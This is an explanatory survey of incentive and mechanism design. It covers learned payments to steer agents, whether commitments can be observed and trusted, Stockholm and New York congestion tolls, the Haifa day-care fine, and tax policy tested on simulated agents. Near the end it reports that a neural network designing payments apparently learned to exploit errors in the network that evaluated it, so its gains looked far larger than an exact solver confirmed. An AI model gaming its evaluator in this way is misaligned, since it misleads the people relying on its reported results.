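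They again searched with payments, but ran two tests at each step. Suppose the planner wants to know how much worse B is than the agent's best action, and knows only that the gap is between 0 and 1. It pays 0.25 for B in one long test and 0.75 in another. If the agent plays B in at least three quarters of a test's rounds, that payment was roughly enough. If the agent plays B in at most a quarter of them, it was not. A result in between means the payment was close to the gap, so the agent may have had little reason to prefer either action. The two payments cannot both be that close to the gap, so at least one test gives a clear answer. With a single agent, each pair of tests shrinks the interval by at least a sixth.

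The tests need to be long. If an agent's regret after N rounds is at most √N, the first two tests take 256 rounds each. By the time the interval is 0.1 wide, each test takes 25,600 rounds. The method still improves on the earlier one for several agents, because its guaranteed number of rounds grows in proportion to the number of action combinations rather than to the fifth power of that number.

The full algorithm mixes learning rounds with steering rounds. In a run of one million rounds, about 32,000 are for learning. Throughout, the algorithm updates a distribution of recommendations to raise the planner's expected payoff, with a penalty if any agent would gain by disobeying. In a steering round, it draws a plan from the average of these distributions and reveals each recommendation only when an agent reaches the point where it applies. An agent who disobeys gets no further recommendations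 in that round.

Yorulmaz and Başar prove that with high probability, and apart from logarithmic factors,

- the gap between actual and intended behaviour shrinks at least as fast as T^(−1/4);
- the planner's shortfall from its best equilibrium without payments shrinks at least as fast as T^(−1/4);
- the average payment to each agent shrinks at least as fast as T^(−1/8).

The bound on payments shrinks slowly, and halving it takes 256 times as many rounds. With two agents and a million rounds, the algorithm has the planner pay each agent a bonus of about 0.18 whenever both obey, in a game where no payoff exceeds 1. The planner also promises about 90 to an agent who obeys when the other does not. It must be able to pay this much, though it seldom has to once the agents have learned to obey.

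In simulations of a stag hunt, the agents began to follow recommendations after the first few updates, when the recommendations were still close to random. They moved more slowly towards hunting stag together, as the algorithm improved its recommendations. In a simplified poker game, the average payments, the gap in behaviour and the planner's shortfall fell over 50,000 steering rounds. The agents in both games used a standard learning algorithm that fits the theory's assumptions, so these results do not show how other learners would respond.

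### Does a new label mean a fresh start?

Yorulmaz and Başar avoid the problem of memory by giving each test its own label, which they call a context. They assume that an agent keeps a separate record for each context, so it starts learning from nothing in a new context and continues from its earlier record when an old one returns. Zhang and colleagues make a similar assumption when they use signals to study several agents.

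The algorithm requires the agent to have low regret in each context separately, which an agent with no external regret overall may not have. Take the agent who earns 0.5 more from A than from B, and suppose that after 1,000 rounds of A the planner starts paying 0.7 for B and attaches a new label. If the agent ignores the label and plays A for another 1,000 rounds, A is still 300 ahead over the whole period, so the agent has no external regret. Within the new context, however, it has a regret of 200, because it would now earn 0.2 more per round from B.

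Ignoring the label may even be sensible for an agent who has learned that A is usually better, because the underlying game is the same in every context. The agent would otherwise have to discard that knowledge many times for the planner's benefit, since narrowing a single gap to within 0.01 can take 26 pairs of tests, each with two new labels. A planner who designed the software agents could program them to keep separate records, but it might then also be able to program their behaviour directly. People are likely to bring old habits to a new payment scheme.

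Yorulmaz and Başar call relaxing this assumption an important direction for further work. For a single agent, the zero-sum method already learns payoffs without labels. Zhang and colleagues leave open how much a planner facing several agents can learn from payments alone. They also ask whether the planner could steer the agents without first learning all their payoffs, which would avoid many of the tests that require fresh starts.

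## Whether agents can see and trust the commitment

All the results so far assume that agents see the planner's commitment before they act and that the planner keeps it. But an agent may see the commitment imperfectly, or see it clearly and doubt that it will last.

### A small error in what the follower sees

A leader in Conitzer's game who commits to D gets 2, because the follower sees D and plays R. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that the leader loses this advantage if the follower sees the leader's action with even a slight error.

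Suppose the leader moves first and cannot take its action back, but the follower sees only a signal that is wrong one time in a hundred. If the follower is certain the leader will choose D, it treats a signal of U as an error and plays R anyway. The leader can then choose U and get 3 instead of 2, so choosing D for certain is not an equilibrium. The only equilibrium in which nobody randomizes is the one without commitment, where the leader plays U, the follower plays L whatever the signal, and each gets 1. The argument works for any error rate above zero.

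Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, objected that Bagwell's conclusion depends on ruling out randomization. If ε is the error rate, there is also an equilibrium in which the leader plays D with probability 1 − ε. The follower answers a signal of D with R. A signal of U is now equally likely to be an error or the truth, so the follower is indifferent after seeing it, and plays R with probability

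(1 − 4ε)/(2 − 4ε).

With an error rate of 1 per cent, this probability is about 0.49, and the leader gets about 1.99 from either action. The follower pays attention to the signal because the leader sometimes plays U. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, found that in generic games with more than two players, too, at least one outcome of the game without noise approximately survives a small amount of noise.

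In a third equilibrium, the leader almost always plays U and gets about 1.01. Van Damme and Hurkens's theory of equilibrium selection favours the equilibrium in which the leader gets 1.99, but how people play is an empirical question.

In *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, Huck and Müller (1998) tested it with a game that has the same incentives as Conitzer's. They assigned 120 economics students in Berlin to three groups of 20 leaders and 20 followers, each with a different error rate. The students played five rounds for money and never met the same opponent twice. In the noisy groups, a numbered chip drawn from an urn determined whether the follower got the right signal. Because play in the noisiest group was still changing in the fifth round, Huck and Müller ran another session with 22 people and ten rounds. The table shows how many leaders chose the action that corresponds to D.

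| Error rate | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 1 per cent | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| 10 per cent, five rounds | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 10 per cent, ten rounds | 3 of 11 | 9 of 11 |

Bagwell's prediction has some support in the first round when the error rate is 10 per cent, but none among experienced players. In the last round with 1 per cent noise, leaders earned the equivalent of 1.85 in Conitzer's game. When the signal showed the action corresponding to D, followers responded as if it were true in all but 16 of 212 cases, and leaders learned to rely on this. Too few followers saw the other signal to show whether they randomized as the equilibrium requires. Huck and Müller expect the leader's advantage to be smaller but still present when players have many actions to choose from.

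### When looking takes effort

Agents may also fail to see a commitment because they choose not to look. According to *The Fragility of Commitment*, if observing the leader has even a small cost, equilibrium payoffs in many standard games, including the usual models of competing firms, are the same as if nobody could observe the leader. A follower who already knows what it would see has no reason to incur that cost, and the leader then has no reason to keep to its plan.

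This result doesn't hold in Conitzer's game, again because of randomization. If looking reduces the follower's payoff by 0.01, there is an equilibrium in which the leader plays D 99 per cent of the time, and the follower looks half the time and otherwise plays R without looking. The leader gets 2 from D and an average of 2 from U, which earns 3 when the follower doesn't look and 1 when it does. *The Fragility of Commitment* finds that commitment regains its value in the standard games too if players are slightly less than fully rational, which fits the behaviour of the students in Berlin.

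The value of commitment also depends on what the follower can observe. *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly* compares a contest, where the follower can pay to see the leader's effort, with a tournament, where it can pay to see how effective that effort was. Commitment loses all its value in the contest if observation has any cost, but keeps all of it in the tournament if the cost is small. This is probably because a tournament follower who has predicted the effort exactly still has a reason to look, since it doesn't know how effective the effort was. Similarly, regular users of a channel with a steady price of 2.5 have little reason to check the price, so they may miss a change.

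### When the planner would rather change its mind

A plan is time-inconsistent if the planner would choose it in advance but not when the time comes to carry it out. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described the problem in 1977 and shared the 2004 economics prize, partly for this work. One of their examples is a government that does not want people to build houses on a flood plain.

Suppose houses on a flood plain would be worth 3 to their owners, a flood would do 5 of damage, and a dam would cost taxpayers 4. The best outcome is no houses and no dam. If the government could bind itself never to build the dam, owners would lose 2 by building, so they would stay away. But once the houses are there, a government that cares about total welfare will build the dam, because 4 is less than 5. Owners foresee this and build. They gain 3 and taxpayers lose 4, so the total is 1 lower than with no houses.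 This loss occurs even though the government cares about total welfare throughout, because it remains free to build the dam later.

A seller has a similar problem with its own future prices. Ronald Coase conjectured in 1972 that a monopolist selling a durable good would lose nearly all its profit if it could keep changing the price. Suppose buyers' values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, each buyer wants one unit, and the good costs nothing to make. A seller bound to a single price charges ½ and earns 0.25 per potential buyer. But once half of the buyers have bought, an unbound seller would like to cut the price for the rest, so buyers who expect the cut will wait. If the seller can change its price every round, and everyone values a payoff in the next round at 99 per cent of the same payoff now, then in the standard equilibrium the seller opens at about 0.09 and earns about 0.045 per potential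 buyer. At 99.99 per cent, it earns only about 0.005. Total welfare rises, however, because nearly everyone buys early, while at a fixed price of ½ half of the buyers never buy.

### Reports to a planner who may use them later

The revelation principle lets a planner consider only mechanisms in which agents report honestly, but it requires the planner to commit to how it will use the reports. In *Contracting with Imperfect Commitment and the Revelation Principle*, Bester and Strausz (2001) showed what still holds when the planner faces one agent and cannot fully commit. The planner can still ask the agent to report its type, and honesty can still be one of the agent's best strategies, but the agent may sometimes lie.

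The firm in the ratchet example wants a job done in each of two years by a contractor whose cost is 2 or 6. Suppose it values the job at 8 each time, and the cost is 2 with probability ¾. In the first year, a contractor who reports a cost of 2 gets the job at a price of 2, and one who reports 6 gets no job. The firm has promised nothing for the second year. If a low-cost contractor always told the truth, the firm would offer 6 in the second year after a report of 6, so a low-cost contractor could gain 4 by lying.

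Now suppose a cheap contractor lies one time in six. Then a third of the contractors who report 6 are cheap. In the second year, the firm can offer them 6, which they all accept, and earn 2, or offer them 2, which only the cheap ones accept, and earn 2 on average. The firm is indifferent, so it can offer 2. Lying then gains a cheap contractor nothing, so honesty and lying one time in six are both best strategies.

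The firm expects to earn 8.25 over the two years. If it paid a cheap contractor enough to be honest every time, it would earn 6.5. If it could commit to offering 2 in both years, it would earn 9.

Doval and Skreta (2021), in *Mechanism Design with Limited Commitment*, show that the planner can get every agent to report truthfully if it limits what it learns. The agent reports privately to a device, which chooses the outcome and gives the planner only a belief about the agent's type. In the example, every contractor would report truthfully, and the device would refuse the job to one cheap contractor in six, chosen at random. The firm would learn exactly as much as before. The design works only if the firm cannot read the reports. Doval and Skreta also find that a seller of a durable good who cannot commit to later terms may do better by rationing the good than by posting a price.

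With several agents, the result of Bester and Strausz does not always hold. *Imperfect commitment and the revelation principle* (Evans and Reiche, 2008) shows that it does hold if the planner can use payments and at most one agent has private information.

### Leaders who can rule out only some actions

Some leaders can limit their later choices without fixing them, as a firm does when it builds a plant of a certain size. In *The Limits of Limited Commitment*, Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier (2022) study a leader who publicly picks one set of actions from a given list of sets. The leader and the follower then act at the same time, and the leader must choose an action from that set.

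In one example, a firm that produces x while its rival produces y earns x − xy − 0.6x². With no commitment, each firm produces 5/11 and earns about 0.124. A leader who could fix its output exactly would produce 1 and earn 0.4. If the leader can only commit to producing either less than 1.5 or at least 1.5, it commits to at least 1.5. The follower then produces nothing, and the leader earns 0.15, which is still more than it earns with no commitment.

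But suppose the leader must choose between a middle range, above 1/8 and up to 1/3, and everything outside that range. In the middle range, it would produce 1/3 and earn about 0.081. The outside set contains 5/11, but if the leader chooses that set, the follower may expect an output of only 1/8 and produce about 0.73 itself. The leader's best reply would then be about 0.23, which it has ruled out, and 1/8 is the best output it has left. The follower's expectation is therefore correct, and the leader earns about 0.024. A leader who fears this will choose the middle range and earn a third less than it would with no power to commit.

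The outcome depends on the follower's pessimism, since producing 5/11 is also an equilibrium within the outside set. A leader never does worse than without commitment if it can count on its favourite equilibrium in every set. A leader whose list divides the possible actions into consecutive intervals earns at least its lowest payoff without commitment. Whether commitment can hurt the leader also depends on how strongly the players react to each other. They react weakly on the shared channel, and the theorem of Bizzotto and colleagues implies that user 1 would get at least 36, its payoff without commitment, whatever the list.

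Bizzotto and colleagues prove that the outcomes are the same if the leader commits to an exact action but the follower learns only which set contains it. The result assumes that a follower who sees an unexpected set believes the leader chose sensibly within it. A rough report of the leader's action can therefore leave the leader worse off than no report.

### What a rule reveals as it operates

Even a planner who keeps its promise can be worse off if agents see how it applies the rule. For example, a lender whose decisions depend on credit conditions gradually reveals those conditions to borrowers. *Calibrated Mechanism Design* (Doval and Smolin, 2026) studies planners who repeatedly apply one rule that depends on a fact only the planner knows.

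In one example, demand for a good is equally likely to be high or low, and only the seller knows which. A buyer values the good at 1 or ½. The higher value has probability ⅔ when demand is high and ⅓ when it is low. The seller gives the good away when demand is low and charges 1.5 when it is high. A buyer with a value of 1 believes demand is high with probability ⅔ and expects to pay 1. A buyer with a value of ½ believes demand is high with probability ⅓ and expects to pay ½. Both are just willing to take part, and the seller collects the full average value of 0.75.

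This works only once, because after one purchase the buyer knows whether demand is high. The buyer then comes back every time if the good was free and never if it cost 1.5.

A calibrated mechanism is one that agents would still accept, and answer honestly, if they already knew everything its repeated use would teach them. Doval and Smolin prove that when the hidden fact does not affect a given type of buyer's value for the good, revealing it is optimal for the planner. The seller then charges ½ when demand is low and 1 when it is high, and earns about 0.58 on average. In some settings, the planner can do more with a rule that also depends on the buyer's past reports, because the planner can then punish a buyer who reports a low value suspiciously often. But a planner who can use payments, as this seller can, gains nothing from such a rule. These results apply to an extremely patient agent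 facing a fact that never changes, and a seller whose demand shifts every week would reveal less.

### Reputation

A leader with no legal or physical way to bind itself may still keep its word to protect its reputation. Drew Fudenberg and David Levine showed in 1989 how much a patient leader can gain this way when it meets a new follower in every round and each follower can see what the leader did before.

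Suppose the followers in Conitzer's game think there is a 1 per cent chance that the leader is of a kind that always plays D. An ordinary leader can imitate that kind by always playing D. A follower plays L only if it thinks the probability of D is at most ½, so each time the leader plays D against L, later followers at least double the probability they assign to the committed kind. Six doublings raise it from 1 to 64 per cent, and every follower then plays R. The imitating leader therefore meets L at most six times and gets 2 in all the remaining rounds.

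In any equilibrium, the leader gets at least as much as it could get by this imitation. If it values each round at 99 per cent of the one before, it gets at least 1.88 on average. At 90 per cent, the guarantee falls to 1.06, little more than it would get without a reputation.

The guarantee also relies on followers who care only about their own round. A patient follower might keep playing L to influence what the leader does later. A reputation for randomizing is harder to build, because one action does not show the probability with which it was chosen. A leader who has promised to play U half the time can deliberately play it today and attribute it to chance, though ten U's in a row would occur by chance only about once in a thousand tries.

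### Outside enforcement and rules that agents can check

A court can hold a planner to a contract only if it can verify the facts that determine payment. Courts are also of little use against a planner who can change the law, such as the government in the flood plain example. A private enforcer may have its own reasons to cheat, like the outsider who gains when a team fails. A contract also will not hold if both sides come to prefer a different one and can agree to replace it.

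Planners can also choose rules that are easy to check. In a sealed-bid second-price auction with bids of 90 and 60, the winner should pay 60. But if the winner sees only its own bid and the price, the seller can claim the other bid was 89 and charge that instead. Mohammad Akbarpour and Shengwu Li call an auction credible if the seller cannot gain by breaking the rules in a way no bidder could detect. They proved in 2020 that, under standard assumptions about bidders' values, no revenue-maximizing auction can at once be credible, collect all bids in one step, and make honesty a dominant strategy.

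An auction can have any two of these properties if it gives up the third. A first-price auction takes sealed bids and is credible, because the winner pays its own bid and the seller has nothing to misreport, but bidders have a reason to bid less than their value. An ascending auction is credible and keeps honest bidding a dominant strategy, but it takes many steps. Suppose values are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, the price starts at 50, and the second-last bidder drops out at 60. The seller could pretend that this bidder was still there and let the price rise to 70. But there is a one-in-four chance that the remaining bidder would drop out before then and leave the item unsold, so the seller would expect 52.5 instead of 60. In the sealed second-price auction, the seller could raise the price safely because it had already seen the bid of 90.

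In the pivot mechanism for public projects, as in the second-price auction, an agent who cannot see the others' reports cannot check its bill.

### What a planner who is learning is bound to

A planner who revises its rule as it learns can commit to the current rule only, or also to the procedure for revising it. This choice determines whether agents who look ahead have a reason to hide what they know. It hardly matters if agents respond sincerely, because they ignore future rules.

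The planner in Doval and Skreta's model is bound only by the current period's rule and can choose the next period's rule freely, like the firm in the ratchet example.

The remedies for misleading answers generally require the planner to commit to a procedure. Waiting 50 rounds before using a response protects the planner only if agents believe that it will wait. But a planner who has learned something useful by round 10 would like to use it in round 11, so the delay is a time-inconsistent plan. Similarly, the agent in *Learning to Lead* knows the planner's algorithm, but that knowledge would be little use if the planner could switch algorithms halfway through.

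A procedure is harder to check than a price. A channel user can compare a price of 2.5 with its bill. To check that the planner revises the price as promised, the user would need the algorithm, the other users' loads and any random numbers the algorithm used.

A planner might instead commit to limited opportunities for revision. *Contracting with escape clauses* (2023) studies contracts that let an agent cancel under conditions set in advance, in return for a new offer later. Such a clause can make the contract fit the agent better but makes the arrangement less efficient over time. The planner could also fix review dates. If it promises to change its price only once a year, every user can see whether it has kept that promise, but not which of the year's responses it used to set the new price.

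## Results from tolls, fines and simulated economies

A road toll is a close real-world match for the price on the shared channel, because each extra car delays the others and a city with cameras can charge for that delay. Stockholm and New York have introduced such tolls, and researchers have measured how drivers responded.

### Stockholm's trial and the years after it

On 3 January 2006, Stockholm began charging vehicles that crossed a ring around the inner city on weekdays. The charge was €2 in the rush hours, €1 for most of the rest of the day and €1.50 in between. The city had announced the charge as a trial and ended it on 31 July. The charge returned in August 2007, after a majority in the city voted to keep it.

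Börjesson, Eliasson and colleagues (2012), in *The Stockholm congestion charges*, compared each month's traffic with the same month of 2005. Crossings of the toll ring were 28 per cent lower in January 2006 and about 21 per cent lower from March to June. Nearly all the commuters who stopped driving across the ring switched to public transport.

Employment, fuel prices and car ownership changed in later years, so the comparison with 2005 became less and less reliable. Börjesson and colleagues corrected for these changes with a model fitted to traffic from 1973 to 2005.

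| Year | Fall in crossings since 2005 | Fall after correction |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 21.0% | 21.4% |
| 2007 | 18.7% | 20.9% |
| 2008 | 18.1% | 20.7% |
| 2009 | 18.2% | 21.9% |
| 2010 | 18.7% | 21.7% |
| 2011 | 20.1% | 22.3% |

The charge's effect on drivers did not fade over time. But the study has no comparison city, so the corrected figures would also include the effect of anything the model left out. The result also did not hold in Gothenburg, which introduced a similar charge in 2013. Drivers' response there weakened within two years, according to *The Swedish Congestion Charges* (Börjesson and Kristoffersson, 2017).

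In the year between the trial and the permanent charge, traffic stayed 5 to 10 per cent below its 2005 level, although roadworks and faulty equipment make this figure uncertain. Some drivers may have discovered alternatives during the trial that they preferred. Such lasting changes could mislead a planner who learns by varying a price, because most of the methods described earlier assume that agents respond only to the current price. If traffic without the charge was 8 per cent below its 2005 level, a planner who compared the trial with the months after it would have estimated the effect at about 14 per cent instead of 21.

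The first euro also had more effect than later ones. When the charge began, it averaged €1.29 in the busy hours and cut traffic in those hours by 22 per cent. In 2016 the city raised the top rate to €3.50, which added €0.94 to the average, and traffic fell by only 5 per cent. The drivers most sensitive to price had already left the road. Börjesson and Kristoffersson also suggest that people treat a free trip differently from one with any price.

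The city could observe every crossing, as the theory requires, but it did not always charge the person who chose to drive. Employers pay the charge for company cars, even on private trips, and because of a 2008 court decision, drivers pay no extra tax on this benefit. After the charge increased in 2016, busy-hour crossings by privately owned cars fell by 12 per cent, while those by company cars rose by 4 per cent.

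*Congestion pricing* (Eliasson, 2017) explains that the exact externality price would differ for every stretch of road and every minute, so no city can charge it. Stockholm uses a simpler scheme, and *Estimating welfare effects of congestion charges in real world settings* (Börjesson and Kristoffersson, 2012) finds that modifying it slightly would produce substantially larger benefits. The paper cites an estimate of about €80 million a year for the existing scheme's net benefit.

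The Stockholm model also bears on whether drivers would accept a toll. In the model, drivers as a group gain even before the city spends the revenue, because some value their time much more than others and because shorter queues also help people who never cross the toll ring. On the shared channel, by contrast, a plain tax left both users worse off unless the planner returned the money.

### New York

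On 5 January 2025, New York began charging most cars $9 a day to enter Manhattan south of 60th Street between 5 a.m. and 9 p.m. on weekdays. Peak hours are shorter at weekends, and the toll is 75 per cent lower overnight. *Less Traffic, Better Transit*, a report by the MTA, the transit authority that collects the toll, says that 27 million fewer vehicles entered the zone in the first year, a fall of 11 per cent, and that the toll raised over $550 million after costs. *New York, MTA say first year of congestion pricing is a success* (2026) reports that average speeds in the zone rose by 4 per cent on weekdays and 6.2 per cent at weekends.

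These before-and-after figures include the effects of everything else that changed in the meantime. Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues (2025), in *The Short-Run Effects of Congestion Pricing in New York City*, used Google Maps trip data to compare New York with a combination of other large American cities. In the first two months, weekday speeds in the zone rose from 8.2 to 9.7 miles per hour, or 18 per cent. But traffic had sped up in most of the other cities too, so they attributed only a 15 per cent increase to the toll. The latest version, *The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing* (2026), puts the effect at 11 per cent and finds little change in air quality, consumer spending or the number of pedestrians.

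The estimate assumes that, without the toll, New York's traffic would have changed as it did in the other cities. If a larger share of New Yorkers than of Bostonians returned to their offices in 2025, for example, the study would understate the toll's effect.

More recent figures are mixed. According to *Twenty months of the toll* (2026), from the data blog SparkyData, fewer vehicles now enter the zone than in the first year, but the city's yellow taxis have slowed. Traffic can slow for reasons unrelated to the number of cars entering, such as a change in the space available to them.

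Speeds also rose outside the zone, especially on roads that lead to it. Most of the benefit to drivers comes from trips outside the zone, because they vastly outnumber tolled trips. An earlier revision by Cook and colleagues estimated drivers' total gain at $14.3 million a week or more, not counting any benefit from spending the toll revenue.

The toll is far below most estimates of the harm a car does:

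- Streetsblog USA's *Is a $15 Toll the Political Sweet Spot for Congestion Pricing* (2023) reports an analysis by Komanoff and Wagner, who proposed a $15 toll and calculated that the full cost of congestion would justify three times as much.
- Streetsblog SF's *The Congestion Pricing Toll Really Should Be $80* (2022) gives its estimate in the title.
- Columbia Business School's *There's Only One Way to Fix New York's Traffic Gridlock* estimates that one round trip from southern Brooklyn to Midtown costs other people $100 to $200 in delays.

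By these figures, the $9 toll is at most a fifth of the right price. But all three figures come from supporters of tolls who wrote before this one began. The last figure also measures the harm on streets without a toll, while the right price is the harm that remains once traffic has fallen to its best level. On the channel, these two amounts were 3 and 2.5, respectively.

A low toll can still produce much of the possible benefit. The Streetsblog SF article calculates that $14, or 17.5 per cent of its ideal toll, would produce 45 per cent of the greatest possible net benefit. On the channel, the same fraction of the ideal price would produce 32 per cent. The street toll probably does better because taking the first few cars off a jammed street saves the most time.

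Drivers also pay the same charge whether they enter the zone and park or drive around in it all day. Taxi passengers pay only $0.75 per trip, and ride-hailing passengers pay $1.50. Ostrovsky and Yang (2025), in *Effective and Equitable Congestion Pricing*, argue that this makes the scheme relatively ineffective inside the zone, where personal cars are a minority.

A city that does not know the right toll could adjust it by trial and error, an approach discussed in the Cato Institute's *The Political Economy of Congestion Pricing*. Singapore already does this. Four times a year, its transport authority compares measured speeds with target ranges, such as 20 to 30 kilometres per hour on main city roads, and revises its charges. Eliasson reports that these revisions substantially affect traffic, but Börjesson and Kristoffersson interpret the evidence from Singapore as showing small and uncertain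 effects.

The premise that the principal commits has held up least well in New York. The state's governor, Kathy Hochul, paused the toll before it started and then revived it at a lower price (Trotter 2026, *How Kathy Hochul Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Congestion Pricing*). The federal government then tried to withdraw its approval, which a judge ruled unlawful. *Feds Characterize Trump As Mercurial King* (Colon 2026) describes the government's appeal in November 2026. A week later, the federal government offered other cities $100 million in grants for traffic projects that can include similar tolls (Nessen 2026, *Trump said congestion pricing would end NYC*).

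Traffic may have responded despite doubt about future tolls because someone deciding whether to drive today needs to know only today's toll. That doubt matters more for lasting decisions. A commuter choosing where to live has little reason to count on the scheduled increases to $12 in 2028 and $15 in 2031.

### A fine that made parents later

In both cities, a price on driving reduced driving. *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), by the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, describes the best-known case of the opposite result. They studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa for 20 weeks in 1998. Parents had to collect their children by 4 p.m., and if they were late, a teacher had to stay with the child. After four weeks, six of the centres announced a fine of 10 shekels, then about $2.70, for each child collected more than ten minutes late. The other four changed nothing.

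At the six centres, the number of late parents rose over the next few weeks and settled at about twice its earlier level. There was no such rise at the other four. The six centres dropped the fine after week 16, but lateness stayed high for the remaining four weeks.

Ten centres are a small sample, and four weeks are too few to show whether the new habit lasted. Gneezy and Rustichini also tested only one size of fine, which was small compared with the monthly fee of about 1,400 shekels. A fine of 100 shekels might well have reduced lateness.

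They offered two explanations. One is that the fine changed what lateness meant to parents. Suppose a parent would pay 15 shekels to avoid the guilt of keeping a teacher waiting. If a fine of 10 shekels makes the extra time feel like a service the parent has bought, the guilt disappears and being late is now 5 shekels cheaper.

The other explanation is that the fine gave parents information. Suppose a parent had feared that each late pickup carried a 2 per cent chance of losing the child's place, a loss equivalent to 1,000 shekels. The expected cost of being late was 20 shekels. If the centre then announces a fine of 10 shekels, this suggests that it will do nothing worse, and a parent who believes so now expects lateness to cost only 10.

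Both accounts explain why lateness stayed high after the fine ended, and the experiment cannot separate them, but they have different implications for the theory. The centres could see who was late and carried out their threat, so those two premises of the theory held. If the fine removed guilt, the agent's payoff u_i depends on the rule, and a planner cannot simply add a payment to it. If the fine revealed how lenient the centre was, the standard model still holds, and the mistake was to announce a penalty milder than the one parents had imagined.

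A second experiment that Gneezy and Rustichini published in 2000 supports the first explanation, since the participants had no penalty to worry about. Pairs of Israeli students went door to door collecting for charity. Those who received no payment collected the most, about 239 shekels per pair. Those promised 1 per cent of what they raised collected about 154, and those promised 10 per cent collected about 219.

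Later studies found this effect, which economists call crowding out, in some settings but not in others. In a Swedish experiment that Carl Mellström and Magnus Johannesson published in 2008, an offer of about $7 cut the share of women willing to become blood donors from 52 to 30 per cent, but had no significant effect on men. When people could give the money to charity instead, the share of women was 53 per cent. Nicola Lacetera, Mario Macis and Robert Slonim studied nearly 14,000 American blood drives and reported in 2012 that gifts brought in more donors and that more valuable gifts had a larger effect, although some of these donors would otherwise have gone to another drive. The results may differ partly because the Swedish offer was cash and the American ones were gifts.

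A payment can crowd out a motive only if people already have that motive. Probably few people in Stockholm felt guilty about driving into town, so the charge had little guilt to displace.

### Taxes tested on simulated workers

Experiments on whole economies are expensive and slow, so some researchers test rules on simulated agents. The best-known early attempt is the AI Economist, which Stephan Zheng and colleagues at the software company Salesforce presented in 2020. Simulated workers collect wood and stone, trade them, and build houses for coins. They differ in skill, and each learns by trial and error to get more coins for less work. A simulated planner, which also learns by trial and error, sets income tax rates and shares the revenue equally among the workers.

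The planner maximizes productivity multiplied by equality. Productivity is the total number of coins earned, and equality runs from 0, when one worker has everything, to 1, when all have the same. An economy with 80 coins and an equality of 0.7 scores 56, while one with 100 coins and an equality of 0.5 scores 50. Another planner could reasonably prefer the second, so the best tax depends on a value judgement built into the measure.

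With four workers, the learned taxes scored 16 per cent higher than those from a leading formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. The workers also found they could reduce their tax by alternating between high and low incomes. But when people recruited online played a simplified version of the game, the learned taxes scored only about as well as the Saez formula.

*LLM Economist* (2025), by Seth Karten and colleagues, replaces these workers with up to 100 language models, each given a background based on US census data. Its planner, also a language model, improved on the Saez taxes in the simulation, but how much a language model says it would work is not evidence of how much a person would work.

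Thoma, Piliouras and Marris (2026), in *Deep Incentive Design with Differentiable Equilibrium Blocks*, point out that work like the AI Economist does not guarantee that its agents reach an equilibrium, so their own method calculates one. One neural network takes the description of a game and proposes payments or taxes. A second network, trained beforehand, predicts the correlated equilibrium that agents would play and how it would shift if the payments changed slightly. The first network uses this to improve its proposals. If there are several equilibria, the second network picks the one in which behaviour is most random, rather than the one that best suits the planner.

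Once trained for a task, the first network can handle any two-agent game of that kind in which each agent has 2 to 16 actions. Thoma and colleagues tried the method on contracts for hidden effort, on taxes that spread computing jobs across machines, and on designing games with a given equilibrium. They checked the results with an exact solver. The table shows the first two tasks.

| | According to the network | According to the exact solver |
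|---|---|---|
| Planner's average gain from the contracts | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Contracts that did no harm | 79% | 52% |
| Average cut in the time to finish all jobs | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| Taxes that did no harm | 88% | 57% |

Most of the gain disappears under the exact solver. Thoma and colleagues suspect that the first network learned to exploit the second one's errors, and suggest retraining the second network on the games the first one produces. With coarse correlated equilibria, more of the gain remained (0.20 instead of 0.33).

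In these simulations, the program carries out every promise and the programmer sets the agents' payoffs. The assumption that agents would play the predicted equilibrium still failed, even though the agents were simulated. A rule tuned closely to a model of human behaviour could fail in the same way, and people differ from their models more than one solver differs from another.

Simulated agents are useful for working out what follows from given payoffs and for finding loopholes before real taxpayers do. They cannot be used to predict how strongly people will respond, because that depends on payoffs the programmer had to assume. For example, if a simulated parent's payoffs are fixed except for a new 10-shekel fine for lateness, the fine will never make that parent late more often.

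Models fitted to human behaviour do better, and researchers can check their predictions. Before the Swedish charges began, planners used a national transport model to predict their effects. Börjesson and Kristoffersson report that the model was accurate for rush hours in both Stockholm and Gothenburg but predicted too small a fall in traffic at quieter times. It may have missed some of the ways people can rearrange a shopping trip, or the effect of putting any price at all on a road that had been free. A planner who relied on it to reach a midday traffic target would have set the charge higher than necessary.
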